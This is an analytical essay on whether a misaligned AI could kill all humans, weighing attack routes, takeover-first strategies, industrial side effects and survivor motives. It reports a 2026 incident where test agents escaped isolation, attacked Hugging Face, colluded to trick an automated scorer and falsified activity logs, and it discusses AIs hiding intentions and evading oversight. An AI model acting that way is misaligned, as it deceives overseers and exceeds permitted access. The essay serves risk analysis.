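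A stronger answer is that a plan can include spare routes. The interference example assumed that everything had to work. If an attacker instead has three routes, each with an independent 70 percent chance of working, and needs any two of them, the plan succeeds 78 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent if it needs all three. Adding a spare route makes success more likely, contrary to what premise 4 suggests. Premise 4 is still true, because it is about routes that the plan requires.

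An attacker would have spare routes only if it could kill everyone without using all of them. For any two of the three routes to be enough, every pair would have to leave no survivors. That would be very hard to achieve if even the best pair in the earlier table left 5.8 million people alive. Preparing spare routes would also increase the risk of discovery.

If one part of the attack failed, it might also reveal who was responsible while people were still able to fight back. The attacker could learn from the failure and try again, as engineers do after a failed test, but the survivors would learn from it too.

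### What the word "capable" assumes

A defender of the reply can answer several of these objections by saying that a sufficiently capable attacker would find a way to hide its preparations, predict what survivors would do, build the robots and allow for interference. If "capable" means able to overcome every obstacle to killing everyone, this is true by definition and gives no information about how likely such an attacker is.

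The same problem can go unnoticed in an estimate. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that an AI will plan better than any human organisation, and a 5 percent chance that an AI will do so and also be able to act anywhere in the world without human help. Suppose also that only the second kind of AI could kill everyone, and that it would succeed 20 percent of the time. The chance of extinction is then 5 percent of 20 percent, or 1 percent. Someone who multiplies the 50 percent by the 20 percent gets 10 percent, because they have used "capable" for both kinds of AI.

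The sceptic can make the reverse mistake by imagining an attacker no more capable than today's systems and concluding that no future attacker could succeed. A complete demonstration would require killing everyone, so the sceptic cannot fairly demand one, but can fairly ask for evidence about each ability separately.

According to Axios, AI would have to become much better at planning over long periods without human direction, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting attempts to shut it down. The 2026 International AI Safety Report judged that current systems could not cause a loss of control. That judgement predates a July 2026 incident at OpenAI, which provided new evidence about another ability, cooperation among many AI agents.

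OpenAI tested the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents. It meant to isolate them from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports their findings.

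Many of the agents had received tasks that errors in the test made impossible. They worked together to trick the automated scorer into passing them anyway, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. METR found that the group reached milestones no agent could have reached alone, often because some agents ran experiments that risked their own chance of passing. One agent became a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all assignments during its active periods. Others passed work on in turn. Of 30 agents that METR sampled at random, nine had received work that originated with the coordinator. The agents also developed conventions for claiming tasks and telling one another to stop.

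This is good evidence that AI agents can divide up a large project without people to organise them, which is the kind of cooperation a joint plan needs. The agents did it within days and without permission, and some took losses for the group.

But the incident also shows how a joint plan can go wrong. The coordinator complained of too many duplicate efforts. More seriously, much of the work rested on a false belief. The agents had found a way to produce the answers they needed within hours, but thought the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to get round this check. METR understands that OpenAI had never put it in place, so the agents could have cheated successfully without most of that work. A group attacking humanity could make an equally basic mistake about where people were or what would kill them, and would have less chance to correct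 it.

The evidence on detection is mixed. Some agents falsified small parts of their own activity records, and METR found such changes in about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated. The activity declined after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, but METR doesn't know why so many ended together, so the decline doesn't show that anyone caught them in time. METR's account is also incomplete, because the datasets left out a small part of the activity and the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

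The agents worked entirely in software, where they could easily repeat failed experiments and exchange messages almost instantly. People at OpenAI powered and maintained the machines they ran on. None of the agents had to build anything, move through the physical world, or find a person who was hiding. The incident is therefore much stronger evidence that a future AI could organise a joint plan than that it could carry one out.

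The most useful evidence about an AI's physical reach would come from industry. If an AI ran a chip factory or a power station for years without human workers, that would answer a large part of the objection that it depends on people. If automated plants still needed people whenever something unexpected broke, the objection would remain strong, however well the software could plan.

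## Whether taking control first would make several attacks unnecessary

A plan that combines several attacks has to kill people who are still free to hide, fight back or switch off machines. Existential Risk Observatory's main objection to the RAND study is that an AI could avoid this problem by taking power first and killing people later. The objection relies on an analogy with conquest. Conquerors usually destroy enough of their opponents' ability to resist that the rest give in, and they seldom kill everyone in the territory they want.

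One reader complained that the Observatory was changing the question, since RAND had deliberately limited its study to ways of killing everyone. That fairly defends RAND's choice of question, but it doesn't support the view that extinction is unlikely, because deaths thirty years after a takeover would count towards extinction too.

### Surrender and its limits

The Observatory's example is the German invasion of the Netherlands in 1940. The bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 of the country's 9 million people, or about 0.01 percent, and the Netherlands then surrendered. The same share of the world's population would be about a million people.

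The figure understates how many people died in the conquest because it leaves out everyone killed in the four days of fighting before the bombing. The Netherlands was also easy to conquer because it was small, flat and next to a much stronger enemy. The Observatory acknowledges the possible objection that the Dutch did not fight very bravely, and replies that history has plenty of other examples. But history also has counterexamples, such as Britain, which did not surrender even though German bombing killed more than 40,000 of its civilians over the following year. As a share of the population, that was at least six times the Dutch figure.

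Who surrendered matters more than the number of deaths. The commander of the Dutch forces surrendered on behalf of the troops who obeyed him. The queen and her government had already left for London and carried on the war from there, and the Dutch East Indies never came under German control. An AI that got every government to surrender would likewise control the people who obey governments. That would include nearly everyone, but not the uncontacted peoples of the Amazon, who don't take orders from the states that claim their land. The sceptic's argument was not about people with addresses, phones and bank accounts, whom a state can find most easily.

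People also need a reason to think surrender will save them. *Commitment problems* arise when one side cannot make a credible threat or promise. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) describes them as an important cause of failures to cooperate, even when both sides have all the information they need. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) adds that AI agents that are reliable day to day might still face extreme pressure to break an agreement when the stakes are high, as they would be if an AI promised to spare humanity in return for surrender.

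*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models the problem as a game between an AI, which can stay peaceful or seize control, and human authorities, who can trust it or strike first. In an equilibrium, neither side could do better by changing only its own choice. If the AI expects to do at least as well from confrontation as from peace, the only equilibrium is conflict. The model does not include surrender as an option, so it is better evidence about whether people would trust an AI beforehand than about whether they would submit to one that was already winning.

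The two halves of the Observatory's reply therefore partly conflict. If people knew that an AI meant to kill them all once it was in control, they would have little reason to stop fighting. The AI would have to hide its intention, form it later, or leave people with no means of resistance. None of these is far-fetched, since people have surrendered before to enemies who then murdered them. The Observatory also expects an AI to weaken people's will to resist by manipulating what they read and believe, and to pay people to work for it.

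### Defeat without extinction

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argued more generally in 2022 that AI systems could defeat humanity. He counts killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everyone as defeat, so two of his three outcomes leave people alive.

His argument doesn't require AI to be much cleverer than people. In his example, training the first AI that can do whatever a person can do from a computer takes 10³⁰ calculations, and running one copy takes 10¹⁴ calculations per second:

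10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years of work

Whoever trained the AI could therefore use the same computing power that training took to run about 300 million copies for a year, more than a hundred times the number of people in the US armed forces and reserves. The copies could earn money, pay for more computers and recruit human allies. Karnofsky compares them to a population planning a revolt, which mostly avoids attacking until it has a real chance of winning.

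The size of this population depends on two very uncertain inputs. If each copy took ten times as much computing to run, there would be 30 million of them. The copies would also need to have the same goal. When a reader asked why they would, Karnofsky answered that nobody could be sure, but that similar training made shared goals reasonably likely.

The AIs in Karnofsky's scenario need to be stronger than organised humanity, but they don't need to be able to reach everyone. They could win by disabling armies and seizing factories, and leave almost all of the world's 8 billion people alive.

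### What control would make possible

The years after the Dutch surrender support the Observatory's view better than the surrender does. The German occupiers used population registers and the help of Dutch officials to deport and murder about three quarters of the Jews in the Netherlands. Control of the country let them find people whom an invading army could not have identified. Yet thousands survived in hiding, even though the country was crowded and had good records and few wild places. The occupation lasted five years, and nobody knows how many would have survived a much longer one.

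An AI that took control first would mainly gain time. Suppose that 1,000 hidden communities remain after a takeover, and that a search has a 10 percent chance of finding each one in any given year. About 349 would still be hidden after ten years, about five after fifty years, and probably none after a hundred. If ten of them were hidden well enough to reduce the yearly chance to 0.1 percent, nine of those ten would probably last a century, but fewer than four would last a thousand years. A single slow, unreliable method, repeated for long enough, could therefore achieve what a quick attack would need several methods to achieve.

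Taking control first works only if the AI stays in control. The Observatory, replying to a reader, gave the AI billions of years. But if each year brought a 1 percent chance of losing control, through a revolt, a rival AI or a breakdown, its chance of keeping control for a century would be only 37 percent. Taking control first removes the need to reach everyone at once, but it requires the attacker to win control and then keep it, and premise 4 applies to those requirements too.

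### Extinction as a side effect

An AI in control might kill everyone without ever looking for survivors. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) quotes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's warning that a misaligned superintelligence would wipe out humanity "either directly or as a side-effect of other operations". *Wouldn’t AI takeover leave survivors?*, an article on the educational website AISafety.info, points to such side effects in reply to the tournament forecasters who thought that killing everyone would be too difficult.

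The article accepts that people in remote places could survive a nuclear or biological attack, but argues that an AI with the world to itself could then expand its industry exponentially, doubling it far faster than any economy grows today. It might cover the land with power stations and data centres, capture the sunlight, or take the planet apart for materials. The AI would not have to find the last survivors, because the places where they lived would stop supporting life. RAND's heating scenario also involves destroying the human habitat, but here nobody needs to intend it.

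The argument makes three assumptions:

- nobody can contest the AI's control, or stop its expansion partway
- the AI is indifferent to people, and has made no deal to spare them
- its industry keeps growing on Earth until people cannot live there

AISafety.info states the first two openly. The third gets less attention, although it has some support from physics. Machines turn nearly all the energy they use into heat. In *Waste Heat and Habitability*, Balbi and Lingam (2024) put today's waste heat at a negligible 0.04 or so watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, compared with 2.7 watts of warming from the greenhouse gases that people have added. But they calculate that if energy use kept growing by about 1 percent a year, a planet like Earth would become uninhabitable within about 1,000 years.

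Growth of 1 percent a year for 1,000 years multiplies energy use about 21,000 times. At 10 percent a year, the same increase takes 104 years, and if energy use doubled every year, it would take a little over 14. Better efficiency would not delay the resulting heating for long. Producing only a tenth as much heat from the same energy would delay it by 231 years at 1 percent growth, but by just over three years if energy use doubled annually. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) also concludes that efficiency cannot avoid this limit, though it sets the limit at a surface temperature of 100°C, and people would die well before the surface got that hot.

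These calculations assume that growth continues. Balbi and Lingam consider that a technological species might instead slow down or expand into space. An AI would also have reason to avoid overheating the planet, since computers run better in the cold. It could get more energy from sunlight already falling on the Earth, which adds less heat than burning fuel. But solar panels need land, and an AI that covered farmland with them could starve people long before the heat killed them.

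One tournament team asked why an AI would confine itself to Earth when there are far more resources elsewhere. Nate Soares answers a similar question in *But why would the AI kill us?*. Part of his answer is that an AI could burn living things for fuel. He says, from memory and without much confidence, that burning the life on a square metre of ground yields about ten times as much energy as collecting a day's sunlight there. An AI could use the extra energy to expand sooner and reach galaxies that would otherwise move out of reach. By that figure, though, solar panels on the same ground would collect as much energy in about ten days, so the argument works only if the AI cares more about those ten days than about everyone alive.

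That makes the assumption of indifference very important. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates that keeping people alive would probably delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month and reduce the resources it could eventually reach by well under a billionth. An AI that cared even very slightly about people might accept that. The notes put the chance that an AI would have at least this slight a motive at perhaps 85 percent, whether the motive came from its own preferences or from a deal with someone else who cared.

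A slight motive to spare people might not be enough. An AI might be extremely impatient, or several AIs might be racing one another and unable to agree to slow down. An AI could also intend to spare people but never do so, much as human organisations neglect easy tasks that aren't priorities. Even an AI that spared people might keep them in a shelter and boil the oceans.

The notes estimate a 25 percent chance of extinction within 300 years if misaligned AIs take over. About 15 percentage points of this come from industrial expansion, 5 from killing during the takeover, and 4 from AIs that actively want people dead. The estimate excludes cases where everyone agrees to become a digital copy, which the strict definition would count as extinction. These numbers are guesses from a self-described low-effort piece, and they depend heavily on the 85 percent figure. One commenter followed the same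 reasoning but thought there was at most a 10 to 15 percent chance that an AI would care even a little, which would make extinction after a takeover more likely than not.

The breakdown is still useful to the debate about survivors. On these figures, only about a fifth of the chance of extinction after a takeover comes from violence that people might escape by being immune, isolated or sheltered. Most of it comes from industry that would eventually reach them wherever they were.

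### How many scenarios begin with a plan to kill everyone

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) classifies events that kill "all or almost all humans" by who, if anyone, intended to kill. It illustrates each of its five categories with a story.

| Whose intention | What happens | Is the aim to kill everyone? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | Machines outcompete people and take over farmland, and people starve | No |
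| States | Automated military responses escalate into a world war | No, each state wants to defeat its enemies |
| Institutions | A robotics company fighting its government releases a disease and keeps the vaccine for its staff | No, the company wants to bargain |
| Individuals | Small groups plan a worldwide attack | Yes |
| AI | AI systems win a war for control, build an economy that needs no people, and then use the survivors as raw material | Not until the AI systems are in control |

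Critch and Tsimerman call the last four intentional, but they include cases where somebody means to kill some people but ends up killing almost everyone. Only the story about individuals begins with a plan to kill all of humanity. Such a plan would be difficult to rehearse, and the story resolves this rather quickly by letting the attackers practise in a simulated world until they have dealt with every problem.

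The five categories cover every possible case, but one of them could account for nearly all the risk, so we can't estimate probability by counting categories. The taxonomy still shows that most of the ways extinction could begin are not planned attacks.

It also gives the sceptic some support. Most of the stories never explain how the last people die. The world war kills almost all humans and the disease kills most of them, which is enough for a threshold of "all or almost all" but not for extinction in the strict sense. Only the story about AI deals explicitly with the survivors, and in that story the AI systems take control first. They keep people comfortable until robots can run the economy, as they would have to if they still depended on humans for maintenance.

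### Whether an AI would bother

Some tournament forecasters saw no motive for an AI to pursue people in remote places. They reasoned that such people would pose no threat, so hunting them down would take a lot of effort for very little gain. One team compared these people to raccoons, which humans have never tried to exterminate because they do little harm. Another team thought that even an AI with an unlimited appetite for raw materials would not search every small island and jungle village for human bodies.

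This argument concerns motive, whereas the claim that no single attack would reach everyone concerns ability. A takeover would make it easier for an AI to kill remote people, but would also give it less reason to do so, because they could no longer threaten it.

The forecasters' argument is convincing for an AI that kills only to protect itself. It is less convincing if the survivors might start rebuilding, since they could then become a threat, and killing a few thousand people once would take less effort than watching their descendants forever. The argument does not apply to an attacker who wants everyone dead as an end in itself, such as the individuals in Critch and Tsimerman's story.

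It also doesn't answer the argument about side effects. An AI with no reason to hunt islanders may have no reason to protect their island either. People have driven many species to extinction by clearing forests, without wanting any of those animals dead. Raccoons do well in cities, so a frog that lives in a single valley would be a better comparison, because its survival depends on what people do with the valley.

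Suppose that after a takeover there is a 15 percent chance that the AI's industry makes the Earth uninhabitable and, if it doesn't, a 50 percent chance that the AI hunts down every survivor. The chance of extinction is then 57.5 percent. If the forecasters are right about motive and the chance of a successful hunt is only 2 percent, the total falls to 16.7 percent. Even if the AI had no motive to kill, the total would not fall below 15 percent, because the risk from industry doesn't depend on that motive. It would be lower only if the AI had a motive to keep people alive, or if there were some reason to expect its industry to stop growing or move elsewhere.

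### When an attacker would still need several routes

The claim that an attacker would need several methods applies when people can still resist and the attacker has to finish before they organise a response or its own machines fail. Such an attacker cannot spend a century searching for hidden communities or wait for its factories to ruin the climate, so it has to reach the survivors of its first method quickly by some other means.

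Control might also be incomplete. An AI could control most of the world while one nuclear-armed state remained outside its power. It would then risk retaliation and could not assume it had unlimited time to deal with anyone who was hiding.

The people most likely to survive an attack mostly could not prevent a takeover. An uncontacted tribe might outlast almost any war, but it could not stop an AI from running the rest of the world. The crew of a nuclear submarine might be able to interfere if they knew what to target.
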